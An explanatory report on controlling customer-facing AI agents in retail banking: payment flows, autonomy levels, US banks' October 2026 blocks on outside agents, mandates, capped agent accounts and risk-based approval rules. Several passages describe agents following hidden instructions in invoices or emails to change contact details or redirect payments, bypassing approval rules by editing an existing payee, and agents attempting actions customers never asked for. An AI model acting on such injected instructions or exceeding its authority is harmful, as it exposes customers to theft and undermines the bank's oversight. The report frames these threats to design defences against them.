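# Controlling and Remediating the Actions of Customer-Facing AI Agents in Retail Banking

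## What banking agents do and how a payment works

An AI agent in retail banking is a program that carries out banking tasks for a customer who asks in ordinary words, such as "pay the plumber" or "put £50 a month into savings". It is built on a language model, a system that learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue and answer it. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers connect it to tools, which are other programs it can call to check an account balance, list recent payments or set up a transfer. The agent plans the steps a task requires and calls these tools to carry them out.

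Banks have long used chatbots to answer questions about lost cards. In 2026 some banks began to let the software move money as well, and customers began using agents made by other companies to deal with their banks. A bank that allows either has to decide who may instruct the agent and how far that authority extends, check the agent's actions before it takes them, and monitor its performance. Some errors will still get through. Remediation means stopping and correcting them, compensating customers and removing the causes.

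### The loop inside an agent

An agent works in a loop. It reads the request, chooses a tool, calls it, reads the result and decides on the next step, which may be another tool call, a question to the customer or a final answer.

Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026) gives a good example. A business owner who banks with Starling, a UK bank used through an app, can type or say, "Put 20% of last month's earnings aside for VAT" (the UK's sales tax). The assistant calculates the amount from the account history and moves the money into a Space, Starling's name for a separate pot within the account. The agent's loop probably runs roughly as follows, with illustrative numbers. The agent calls a tool that lists last month's incoming payments, which total £9,000. It calculates 20%, which is £1,800, then calls a second tool to move that amount into the VAT Space,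 reads the confirmation and tells the owner.

Suppose that £2,000 of the £9,000 was a loan from the owner's sister. Earnings were then £7,000, and the right transfer is £1,400. To get this right, the agent has to notice the loan or ask the owner. A standing order requires no such judgement, because it sends the same amount to the same place every month.

That freedom separates agents from older automation. Mills (2026) wrote *The Mills Review* for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms in the UK treat their customers. Mills complains that companies now call rules-based workflows with little autonomy "agentic", and uses the word only for systems that decide for themselves how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a human.

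Errors also build up over a loop. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will get ten steps in a row right only about 90% of the time (again, illustrative figures). Mills cites measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, showing that the length of software task leading models can finish alone rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The increase shows how fast the models are improving, but METR measured it at roughly 50% reliability, which is useless as a standard for payments.

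### Reading, acting, and whose agent it is

In the VAT example, the first tool call only read information. The second was an action, meaning anything an agent does that changes money or settings. If an agent misreads something, the customer gets a wrong answer and may do something expensive because of it, but the agent hasn't changed the account. A wrong action does change the account, and somebody has to change it back. Preparing a payment stops just short of being an action, because a form the agent has filled in moves no money until someone sends it.

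The language model produces a request to call a tool, and ordinary software then runs or refuses the request, so the model has no direct access to the bank's records. A bank can therefore limit what an agent does without having to trust the model's judgement, either by giving the agent only tools that read data or by checking requests before they run.

How much of this a bank can do depends on who runs the agent. A bank's own agent is one the bank supplies and runs for its customers. Starling's assistant is one of these, even though it uses Google's Gemini model, because Starling chooses the tools and can keep a record of the conversation. An outside agent comes from another company, and the customer uses it to reach the bank, which may receive only the finished instruction. If the outside agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank's systems may be unable to tell the agent from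 the customer. This is one reason several large US banks refused such logins in October 2026, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* recounts.

UK firms have to consider outside agents even if they build none themselves. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA wants firms to work out how they would know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also wants them to consider whether it is appropriate to accept payment instructions from an agent.

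### One payment, step by step

The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* describes Starling's newest feature. A customer tells the app to pay a tradesperson, the assistant prepares the payment, and the customer authorises it with a tap. The steps below use an illustrative payment of £180 to a plumber whose account is at another bank, and describe how bank payments generally work.

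1. Instruction. The customer says whom to pay and how much. The agent turns this into a payment order with the fields a bank's system needs: the paying account, the recipient's name and account number, the amount, the date.
2. Authentication. The bank obtains proof that the person giving the instruction or approval is the customer, for instance a fingerprint or a passcode on a phone it already recognises. Approval is something else, namely the person's consent to this one payment, with this amount and this recipient. A single tap with a fingerprint can supply both, so people easily run them together.
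3. Checks. The bank's software compares the order with the balance and the account's limits, compares the recipient's name with the name on the receiving account where the route supports that, and scores the payment for signs of fraud.
4. Commitment. The bank books the £180 against the customer's account and from that moment must carry the payment out. Until then it can drop the payment and no money has gone anywhere.
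5. Sending. The bank hands the payment to a payment route, the system that carries it, and the plumber's bank credits the plumber.
6. Settlement. The two banks square up with each other, typically across accounts they hold at the central bank.

In practice, the order of these steps can vary. Most customers have logged in before they say anything, and a bank may check the recipient's name while the customer is still looking at the form.

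The language model is used only in the first step. The later steps rely on systems that banks already had, which they designed mainly to catch impostors, empty accounts and fraud. Suppose the customer has two plumbers among their saved recipients and the agent picks the wrong one. The customer is genuine and has the money, the name matches the account, and the fraud score is low because the customer has paid this person before. Steps two to six will therefore not stop the payment unless the customer notices the mistake on the screen before tapping to confirm.

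The last three steps work differently on each payment route. With an internal transfer, both accounts are on the same bank's books, so the bank completes the payment on its own by changing two entries. With a card payment, the customer's bank promises the money at approval, and the shop's bank collects it at settlement, often a day or more later. With an instant bank transfer, the money reaches another bank within seconds at any hour, and the recipient can spend it before anyone has checked the payment again. On the UK's Faster Payments system, the recipient has the money before the banks settle, because they settle in batches. How much a bank can recover after a mistake depends heavily on which route the agent used.

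### Five roles for the human

Mills describes autonomy by what is left for the person to do, on a five-level scale that draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each level is named for the human's role. This confuses people at the "consultant" level, where the agent leads and consults the human.

| The human's role | What the AI does | Banking example from Mills |
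|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task on demand | Explains the features of an account |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Compares savings products as the customer refines the criteria |
| Consultant | Leads, and asks the human for guidance | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, and the human authorises the key steps | Gets a transfer or an application ready for approval |
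| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance, and the human monitors | Executes approved actions and logs them for review |

For payments, the biggest step is from approver to observer. An approver sees the payment before the bank commits to it, whereas an observer finds out afterwards and can be protected only by limits that somebody set earlier, perhaps months earlier and with other payments in mind. Mills expects the harder problems of consent, accountability and redress to arise at the observer end of the scale, but does not predict that every banking task will reach it.

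The scale classifies tasks better than products, because a customer's role changes with the task. A Starling customer is an operator when asking how many direct debits they pay and an approver when paying the plumber. The VAT command is harder to classify. The transfer follows directly from the command, and Starling's announcement mentions no second confirmation, so the customer approves a calculation without having seen its result. However, the money stays in the customer's own account, and the customer can correct a mistake with another transfer.

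### Products that customers can use now

Starling is the clearest UK case of a bank's own agent in general use. The bank began rolling out Starling Assistant on 20 March 2026 to personal current account customers, who have to opt in. Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) presents the launch as a national first. Customers can ask the assistant to work out how much to save each month for a £500 trip and then set up the automatic transfers, or to create Spaces for groceries and bills and fill them on payday. It also organises bill payments. A fair part of its work, though, is reading or explaining. It counts direct debits, makes quizzes out of the customer's spending and explains how to create a gambling block.

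The business version went live for all business customers on 24 August. A few days earlier, the bank had started adding "smart tools", which are ready-made prompts for jobs such as building a savings plan (Starling Bank, *Starling to release weekly 'smart tools' that supercharge money management*, 2026). Voice payments came later, and Starling plans to offer them to all retail customers by the end of 2026. A similar feature for small businesses is due after that. It would let an owner upload a picture of a bill and tell the assistant to pay it.

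Revolut (2026) also started rolling out AIR, an in-app assistant, to UK customers on 9 April, and promotes it as a way to navigate the app and get an overview of one's money. Zopa, another UK bank, moved into voice banking in September, according to Tech.eu's *Zopa moves into AI voice banking services* (2026). In Canada, the financial company Wealthsimple launched Penny in November. Head Topics' *Wealthsimple launches AI assistant Penny for banking and trading tasks* reports that Penny can prepare transfers and stock trades but that only the client can send them. In the same article, a Wealthsimple director of software development argued that most of the friction is in preparing a transfer with the right contact and amount. If so, a bank can offer most of the convenience while still requiring the customer's approval, as Starling does for payments to other people.

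### Trials, and a product by invitation

Payments through outside agents are at an earlier stage. Santander (2026) announced on 2 March that it and Mastercard had completed a payment made by an AI agent, using Agent Pay, Mastercard's system for bringing agents into card payments. The payment ran through the bank's live infrastructure, within preset limits and permissions, but in a controlled environment, and Santander said it was not a commercial rollout.

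Three months later, an agent made a purchase in the Netherlands, again on Mastercard's network (Mastercard, 2026). A cardholder at the bank ING was looking for an anniversary present. A merchant's agent found concert tickets within the budget, showed a selection, and completed the purchase only after the cardholder had explicitly approved it. ING played the central role in authorising the payment, and Worldline, a payment processor, handled the processing. The transaction also carried markers that let ING recognise it as an agent's, which a bank cannot do when an agent uses a customer's password.

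Both announcements use the words "Europe's first". The second adds "in production", but this is a minor distinction because Santander had also used live systems. Each announcement describes a single successful purchase under close supervision. This is good evidence that the connections between agent, shop, network and bank work, but it does not provide an error rate.

Later trials used a wider range of methods. The Paypers' *Worldline, ING and Visa complete live agentic payment pilot* describes a purchase in Germany that ING and Worldline worked on with Visa. The consumer first set the terms, including what to buy and when. A merchant's agent then found a product, and the consumer authenticated with a passkey, a login credential that replaces the password. In the UK, GoCardless (2026), a company that collects bank payments for businesses, took a recurring charity donation through an agent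 in September, directly from a bank account without a card. The payment was part of AI Live Testing, an FCA programme in which firms try out AI systems under real conditions with the regulator's oversight. One-off payments followed in October. GoCardless now invites the public to try the checkout, so it is moving from a trial towards a product.

Wirex, a payments company that works with stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency), has gone furthest in letting an agent pay without asking. Wirex (2026) launched its agent, Navoka, in November, by invitation only. Navoka has its own bank account and debit card. The user sets spending limits, daily caps and a list of permitted merchants. In Mills's terms, the user is an observer of payments that follow these rules and an approver of any others, which wait until the user approves them.

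### How many firms use agents, and how freely

The best count for the UK is the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the two regulators published on 26 October. It drew answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full version with the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for those 105. Some 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. By type of use:

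- 80% had agents that support decisions by people
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. The 46% is less dramatic than it looks, because software can carry out many actions under tight rules while deciding very little.

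Customers don't see most of this use either. The most common agents help staff with office work or write code. Only 16% of the firms used agents for automated communication with customers, or 34% including planned deployments. At most 9% used agents to start payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. Few of these firms therefore expect to have an agent that prepares payments for the public soon.

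Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the survey percentages describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Those firms include insurers and investment companies, so the percentages for retail banks could be higher or lower. The survey also covers only what firms deploy, which leaves out customers' own agents.

On that side, the evidence is about intentions. In a YouGov poll of 2,184 UK adults for GoCardless in November 2026, 13% said they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next twelve months. The figure was 20% among people aged 18 to 24 and 7% among those over 55. Mills's consumer research, which used a broader question, found that about one in five UK adults was open to AI making decisions for them. Demand was strongest in debt advice, pensions and investments, where a wrong decision costs far more than a misdirected £180.

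## Whether to let outside agents act on accounts

On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant that can browse websites, fill in forms and buy things. Ten days later it was the top app in Apple's App Store, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits*. Muse can read a customer's balances and transactions through Plaid, a company that passes account data from banks to apps with the customer's permission. Plaid's announcement doesn't describe Muse moving money between banks. But some customers have given AI agents their bank passwords, which lets an agent do anything the customer could do.

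A bank whose customers turn up with such agents has four broad choices, and it can combine them.

| The bank's choice | What it protects | What it costs the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Block outside agents | Both money and account data | No help from an outside agent, not even advice that draws on the account |
| Allow reading only | Money, though data still leaves the bank | The customer has to make every payment and transfer by hand |
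| Allow actions from a separate account with limited funds | All the money outside that account | The customer has to keep the account topped up, and the agent can't manage the main balance |
| Allow actions under a verified mandate, the record of what the customer has authorised | Money beyond the mandate's limits | Some work to set up, a choice of only those agents the bank can verify, and exposure to errors within the limits |

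Blocking is harder than it sounds, because a customer who can't connect an agent officially can still hand over a password.

### Why an agent with a password looks like the customer

When a customer logs in, the bank's system checks the username and password, may ask for a code sent to the customer's phone, and then opens a session. It treats every click in that session as the customer's. If the customer gives an agent the login details and the code, the agent can log in the same way. According to National Law Review, the agent then has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. A customer who only wanted help with an electricity bill has given the agent the power to add recipients, change the contact address and empty the savings account.

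Banks can still look for indirect signs, such as a browser running in a data centre or a form filled in faster than a person can type. A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. This claim is hard to verify because a bank can only count the agents it notices. An agent running on the customer's own laptop would also show fewer of these signs.

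The usual alternative to a shared password is a token. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses what the agent may do. The bank then issues the token, a long string of characters that the agent presents with each request. The bank's software looks up what the token permits and refuses everything else. The bank can shut the agent out by canceling the token. With a shared password, the customer has to change the password, and the bank may also have to remove a device that the agent registered.

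### What the US banks said in October

JPMorgan Chase was the first to move against outside agents. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, and a spokeswoman confirmed that it already blocked them from operating retail accounts (Cybernews, *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*). Agents can still read some data through Plaid and similar connectors, but they can't send money or pay bills. The bank has set no date for allowing more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Under its rewritten customer agreement, from 1 January 2027 a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, so the bank intends the customer to bear the risk if an agent gets past the block.

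Charles Schwab, a brokerage that also runs a bank, followed a day later. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in for clients (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). He said it blocked major agents ten to twenty times a week, and saw this as a sign that people aren't yet ready to trust AI with their accounts (Digital Trends, *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*). That is a tiny number for a firm with $13.3 trillion in client assets, but it excludes any agents that Schwab mistook for clients.

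Schwab is also building an official connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. Agents will be able to use it to check balances and do research, but not to move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this limit comes from the permissions Schwab sets, because MCP doesn't make a connection read-only by itself. Schwab could therefore allow some actions later without building a new channel.

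Bank of America gave the clearest conditions for relaxing its policy. On 14 October it said it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it developed protocols for deciding who is liable when an AI authorises a payment. It also wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent providers so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved (The Paypers, 2026). On 16 October Citi stated the plainest rule, which bars outside agents from logging in to a customer's account or transacting directly on its digital platforms, though certain open banking providers may read limited data.

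In practice, the four policies differed little that month. All let approved connectors read account data, and none let an outside agent move money.

Wells Fargo instead left outside agents free to connect and changed its terms from 24 November so that customers use them at their own risk. National Law Review summarises the terms as treating every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaiming any duty to monitor agents. Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder. It warns that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, and reserves a right to block particular tools.

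On 22 October Axios reported that banks were finding agents inside customers' accounts. Some agents seemed to attempt things that customers hadn't asked for, and some had contacted customer service centres, which blocking them from the website would not prevent. However, there is little evidence of harm, and the banks were mostly acting on what could go wrong. Gulf News found no confirmed report of a customer losing money, and Morgan Stanley, which had also begun blocking agents, said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

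### November and December

After that, the banks turned to warnings and contracts. In late October, Bank of America told customers not to share passwords with AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords with AI*. In November, Citi changed its user agreement to make customers responsible for what outside agents do in their accounts, and Citizens and PNC made similar changes. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that customers take on no such extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

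By early December the policies had diverged further. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* says PNC's new agreement, effective that month, forbids agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, which would allow for a list of approved agents. Ally simply tells customers that they are responsible for the AI services they authorise. The section on who bears the loss discusses whether such terms hold up against consumer protection law.

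Some technology companies have moved towards the banks' position. Google added a read-only feature for analysing spending to Gemini, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November. David Sacks, an investor quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), considers read-only access a sensible interim step but wants banks to support agents that customers direct. He cites American Express, which Muse users can connect officially, with controls to limit or revoke the agent's access.

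UK banks have less freedom to refuse outside agents. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must generally accept payment orders from an authorised payment initiation provider, a firm that starts payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. The bank can deny such a firm access only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. EU law has an equivalent rule. An agent that works through one of these firms therefore has a legal way to start payments, and a UK bank that copied Citi would have to exempt it.

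### What an agent would have to prove

Suppose an outside agent asks a bank to pay a plumber £180. Before acting on the request, the bank would need proof of several things:

- which agent is asking, and which company answers for it
- which customer it is acting for
- what that customer has authorised, which is the job of the mandate
- that the customer hasn't withdrawn the authority since
- that this request came from this agent, and that nobody has altered or copied it on the way

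Digital signatures can handle the last item. The agent's company creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and gives the other to the bank. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the bank checks the signature with the other. If someone changes £180 to £1,800 after the agent signs, the check fails. A unique number in each request stops anyone from sending the same one twice. But a valid signature only shows that the sender holds the secret key. Somebody still has to confirm that the key belongs to a real company and that the company accepts responsibility for the agent.

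A register could do this, but Mills found that the UK has no register of AI agents and no requirement to verify them. A UK bank can look up a payment firm on the FCA's register of authorised firms, but not the agent instructing the firm. Each bank therefore has to vet agents itself or rely on someone else's list, such as a card network's. If banks vet separately, small agent developers will have to pass the same checks many times, and customers will probably have to choose among a few large developers.

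Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol for signalling that a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help a bank tell the agent from the customer, but it wouldn't show what the customer had allowed the agent to do. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that Singapore's financial regulator plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol. In the meantime, the regulator's head has urged people not to give agents their account details.

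*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that technical protocols aren't enough on their own. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority was entitled to. The paper proposes a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person, with legal terms that software checks at each action. The proposal is still only a design, and the paper lists empirical validation among the open questions. For a bank, the useful part is the more modest idea of tying each agent to a legal person, because it gives the bank someone to pursue when a payment goes wrong.

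US law doesn't settle who counts as a customer's representative either. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data for free with third parties the customer had authorised. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court halted enforcement, and the April 2026 deadline for the largest banks passed without effect. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review. It hasn't decided whether banks may charge for access or whom they must treat as an authorised representative, so a US bank that builds a channel for agents now may have to rebuild it.

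Even perfect proof of identity would not prevent some errors. If a criminal hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them, the bank receives a properly signed request from a genuine agent with a valid mandate. The mandate's limits would still cap the loss.

### Safety or cheap deposits

The banks say they restrict outside agents for safety. According to Digital Trends, Wurster said that neither Schwab nor the client can control an outside agent, and that it is unclear who would be liable for a mistake. Some payments are also very hard to get back. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," said Danny Lohrfink of the financial software company Wealth.com in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. Regulators, who have no stake in bank profits, have privately welcomed the restrictions.

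Lohrfink also described the other motive. Banks pay little or nothing on checking accounts (the US name for current accounts) and lend the money out at higher rates. They can do this because most customers don't bother to move their money. An agent could do it for them every day, moving spare cash to whichever account pays the most interest.

Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, set out this scenario in a note on 27 September. He compared eleven online products paying between 3.3% and 5% with national averages of 0.1% for checking accounts and 0.4% for savings accounts, according to Orth's article *Apollo* on the German site wallstreetONLINE. On an illustrative balance of $10,000, that is $10 a year in an average checking account and $330 to $500 in the online products. Sløk warned that banks could lose a large share of their cheap deposits if every household used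 agents to get the best return on its cash. That is unlikely to happen soon, so the scenario is best read as an upper bound on the losses.

The figure of $47 billion a year that reports often attach to this warning comes from a separate calculation in the Financial Times. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them close to half their combined annual earnings. iProfesional's *Agentes de IA que asisten a ahorristas podrían costarle a los bancos* gives the same sum but says the full loss is unlikely, since people keep money in these accounts to cover automatic payments and emergencies. Charlie Scharf, who runs Wells Fargo, called the fear "completely overdone" because customers can already move money online quickly.

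Even a much smaller shift would hurt banks. In 2025 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that if 5% to 10% of current account balances moved to the best available rates, banks' total profits from deposits could fall by 20% or more, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks’ AI cost-cutting benefits won’t last, will ‘erode’ profits*. Similar money is at stake in the UK, where Mills counts £300 billion in low-interest accounts.

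The banks' behaviour is consistent with both motives, safety and keeping deposits. JPMorgan is piloting Smart Cash, its own tool for moving customers' spare money from checking accounts into higher-yielding brokerage products, while it bars outside agents from doing much the same job. A bank can control its own tool far better than an outside agent, but Smart Cash also keeps the customer's money at JPMorgan. Wells Fargo has as much reason as its rivals to protect low-interest deposits, yet it didn't impose a general block. Its chief executive doesn't expect those deposits to leave, which may explain why.

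Safety concerns justify refusing agents that log in with customers' passwords, even if banks also have other motives. They are a weaker reason to refuse an agent that the bank can identify and limit. Banks' motives will be easier to judge once they can verify agents. If a bank then lets agents pay bills of any size but still stops them from moving savings to a competitor, security will not explain the restriction well.

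### A separate account for the agent

Banks can allow some actions before a register exists. Robinhood, a US brokerage app, has built a trading interface that gives the agent its own account. According to an Observer article by a contributor from the digital-asset bank Sygnum, the agent can read the customer's whole portfolio but can trade only with the funds allocated to it. For example, if a customer with $20,000 at the brokerage allocates $500 to the agent, and the agent's account can't borrow, the worst possible trading loss is $500. This limit applies whether the agent misunderstood the customer, followed a hidden instruction or was an impostor from the start. It doesn't protect privacy, because the agent can still see the other $19,500 and might leak what it sees.

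Banks would have to adapt the design, since payments fail differently from trades. A customer still owns something after a bad trade, even if it has lost value, but a payment to the wrong recipient is a total loss unless the money comes back. A sensible bank would therefore start with a small balance and let the agent pay only recipients the customer has already approved. The Observer article gives no loss figures for Robinhood's accounts, so the case for copying them rests on the cap, which limits how much a customer can lose, rather than on a record of safe use.

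An agent with £300 in its own account can pay the electricity bill and buy train tickets, but it can't search for the best rate on the customer's £15,000 of savings, which is the job that would earn the customer most and cost the bank most. The bank therefore has few commercial reasons to refuse this arrangement. It would need to switch off overdrafts and automatic top-ups on the agent's account, because either would remove the fixed limit on what the agent can spend.

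## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

A capped account limits what an agent can lose, but agents such as Starling's work on the customer's main account. For these agents, the bank has to decide how much to involve a person in each kind of action. The agent can act alone, leaving only an entry in the account history, or act and then notify the customer. It can ask for approval first, or pass the request to the bank's staff. The bank can also withhold the tool for an action, so that the agent can never take it.

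Customers lose money if the rules are too loose. If the rules are too strict, the agent becomes a slow version of the banking app, and customers may start to tap "yes" without reading.

### What makes one action riskier than another

Banks already set limits by amount, but amount alone is a poor guide because it doesn't show whether the customer can get the money back. A customer can undo a £5,000 transfer into their own savings pot in seconds, but may never recover £200 paid to a stranger. Whether a payment can be recovered depends on the payment route.

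Whether a notification helps depends on how quickly the harm occurs. If an agent schedules the wrong payment for next Friday, a message today gives the customer days to cancel it. If the agent sends an instant payment, the message arrives after the money has gone. Some harm is slow and easy to miss. If an agent cancels the direct debit for home insurance, there is no visible problem until the insurer ends the policy and the customer needs to claim.

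The bank also has to consider what an action makes possible next. Saving a new payee (a recipient of payments) moves no money, but it removes an obstacle to paying that recipient later.

Singapore's banks already combine several of these tests, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). Seven large banks reject transactions that rapidly drain a personal account, or hold them for 24 hours. The rule covers accounts with at least S$50,000 and applies a 50% threshold to each account. It exempts recurring standing instructions and bills from organisations that the bank recognises as billers, which a thief would struggle to exploit. Customers can't exempt other recipients in advance, presumably because a scammer would talk them into it. The banks adopted these safeguards to meet official guidelines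 on scams, but the hold would also slow a malfunctioning agent.

### The expected loss from one action

A simple formula combines the amount with recoverability:

Expected loss = p × [A × (1 − r) + C]

Here p is the chance that the agent makes an error, A is the amount, r is the share of the money the bank recovers, and C is the follow-on cost, such as late fees and staff time spent on the complaint. All the numbers below are illustrative.

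An agent might take a £500 action with an error rate of 0.5%. If the action is an internal transfer, the bank recovers everything (r = 1) and the knock-on cost is £5, so the expected loss is 0.005 × £5 = £0.025. If it is a payment to a new payee, the bank might recover 40% (r = 0.4) and face a knock-on cost of £20. An error would then cost £300 + £20 = £320, and the expected loss would be 0.005 × £320 = £1.60.

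| Chance of error (p) | Internal transfer of £500 | Payment of £500 to a new payee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.005 | £0.32 |
| 0.5% | £0.025 | £1.60 |
| 2% | £0.10 | £6.40 |

The payment is 64 times as costly as the transfer at every error rate in the table. An agent that makes fewer errors lowers the cost of both, but the payment still needs more care. In practice, p will differ between actions, because picking a savings pot is easier than copying an account number from a photographed invoice. A bank therefore needs a separate error rate for each action, which the section on testing covers.

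### Losses that an average hides

Suppose customers ask the agent to make 10,000 payments to new payees. At an error rate of 0.5%, 50 payments go wrong and cost £320 each, a total of £16,000. Now suppose the agent changes 10,000 phone numbers and makes only one error, which lets a thief take £16,000 from one customer. The expected loss is £1.60 per action in both cases, but in the second case one customer loses the whole amount, which might be a house deposit.

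A bank therefore needs a second test, based on the worst credible loss from a single error. If that loss is above some ceiling, the agent shouldn't act alone, however rarely it errs.

The recovery rate also averages over differences between customers. An r of 0.4 could mean that every customer gets 40% back, or that four in ten get everything back and the other six get nothing. In the second case, each customer who gets nothing loses £520, including the knock-on cost, rather than the £320 given by the formula.

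Errors can also occur in clusters. If a faulty update makes the agent choose the wrong payee in 20% of cases for one afternoon, 5,000 payments would produce 1,000 errors instead of the usual 25. At a large bank, the annual average would barely change, but staff would have to trace 1,000 payments at once and would probably recover a smaller share of the money.

### Why a settings change can be riskier than a payment

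A settings change moves no money, so A is zero and C accounts for the whole loss. A bank that sorts actions by amount would treat changing a phone number as if it could cause no loss.

Suppose an agent follows hidden instructions in an email and changes the customer's registered phone number to a criminal's. The bank then sends its security codes and payment alerts to the criminal, who can reset the password, add a payee and empty the account without the customer being alerted.

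Criminals already do something similar without agents. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) counts more than 5,100 complaints since January 2025, with losses above $262 million, or roughly $51,000 per complaint, though the victims include businesses. The criminals typically tricked the owner into giving away login details. In nearly all of those cases, they changed the password, which locked the owner out. They then quickly wired the money out, often to accounts linked to cryptocurrency wallets.

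Other settings changes do their damage differently:

- A wrongly saved payee spoils every later payment to that name. The later payments also look safe, because the customer has paid this "plumber" before.
- A higher payment limit makes every later error bigger. With the illustrative figures above, raising the limit from £500 to £5,000 raises the worst loss on a payment to a new payee from £320 to £3,020.
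- Closing an account needs no criminal to do harm. The customer's salary bounces, direct debits fail, and the bank may be unable to reopen the account under the same number.

Singapore's payment guidelines treat several of these changes as "high-risk activities". MariBank's *e payment user protection guidelines* lists adding payees, raising payment limits, turning off transaction notifications and changing contact details. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dealing with Digitally Enabled Scams* (2023), the regulator's reason is that such changes let a scammer quickly move large sums without triggering an alert. Since 16 December 2024, banks have had to block these activities for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

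The EU's Payment Services Regulation takes a similar approach. The text that negotiators agreed (Council of the EU, 2026) requires strong customer authentication, meaning at least two separate proofs of identity, for riskier online changes, including higher spending limits, new passwords and new contact details. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December, but most of the rules won't apply until late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

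Neither list includes closing an account. The rules are meant to stop fraud, so a bank that copied them for its agent would miss actions that are dangerous simply because the agent might misunderstand.

### Actions that nobody can undo

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes building recoverability into the software that controls an agent. The design has five layers, or planes. A reasoning plane decides whether an action may go ahead, and the other four enforce the decision on the network, identities, devices and data.

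The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the final record. The most important one for payments is just before an action takes effect outside the agent's own system. The software can block the action until then, but afterwards it needs a second, compensating action to offset the first. Tallam takes this idea from the "saga" pattern in database design, which breaks a long transaction into steps and pairs each with an action that undoes it.

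Some actions have no compensating action. Policy writers therefore classify actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and the agent needs explicit authorisation for any non-compensable action. In the formula, r is close to 1 for a compensable action and close to 0 for a non-compensable one.

Tallam applies this to a bank agent that helps a customer service representative. The agent can read accounts, explain transactions, start transfers and update payee details. The design treats every transfer as non-compensable and sends it to a person before the bank commits it. The design also blocks the agent from reading an account and then updating a payee, because the two steps together could redirect money.

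This is too blunt for a retail agent. A transfer between the customer's own pots is easy to reverse, so the bank should classify each action together with its recipient and payment route. Banning the agent from updating a payee after it has read an account would also block an honest request from a customer whose plumber has changed banks. Asking for approval would be enough in that case.

Whether an action needs approval should depend on what it achieves, regardless of which tool the agent uses. If a bank requires approval for payments to new payees, an agent could get around the rule by changing an existing payee's account number and then paying that payee. A rule requiring approval for any payment to an account number the customer hasn't paid before would apply in both cases.

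Tallam tested the core decision software, which averaged about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision. The agent and the enforcement layers were simulated, so there is no evidence yet that the classification reduces losses. Tallam also concedes that it leaves the problem of irreversible actions to whoever writes the policy, and that people who get too many requests with too little context will approve them without thinking.

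### Whether customers read approval requests

A bank that asks people to approve every action may end up with less protection than one that asks rarely, if people stop reading the requests. Experiments support part of this argument.

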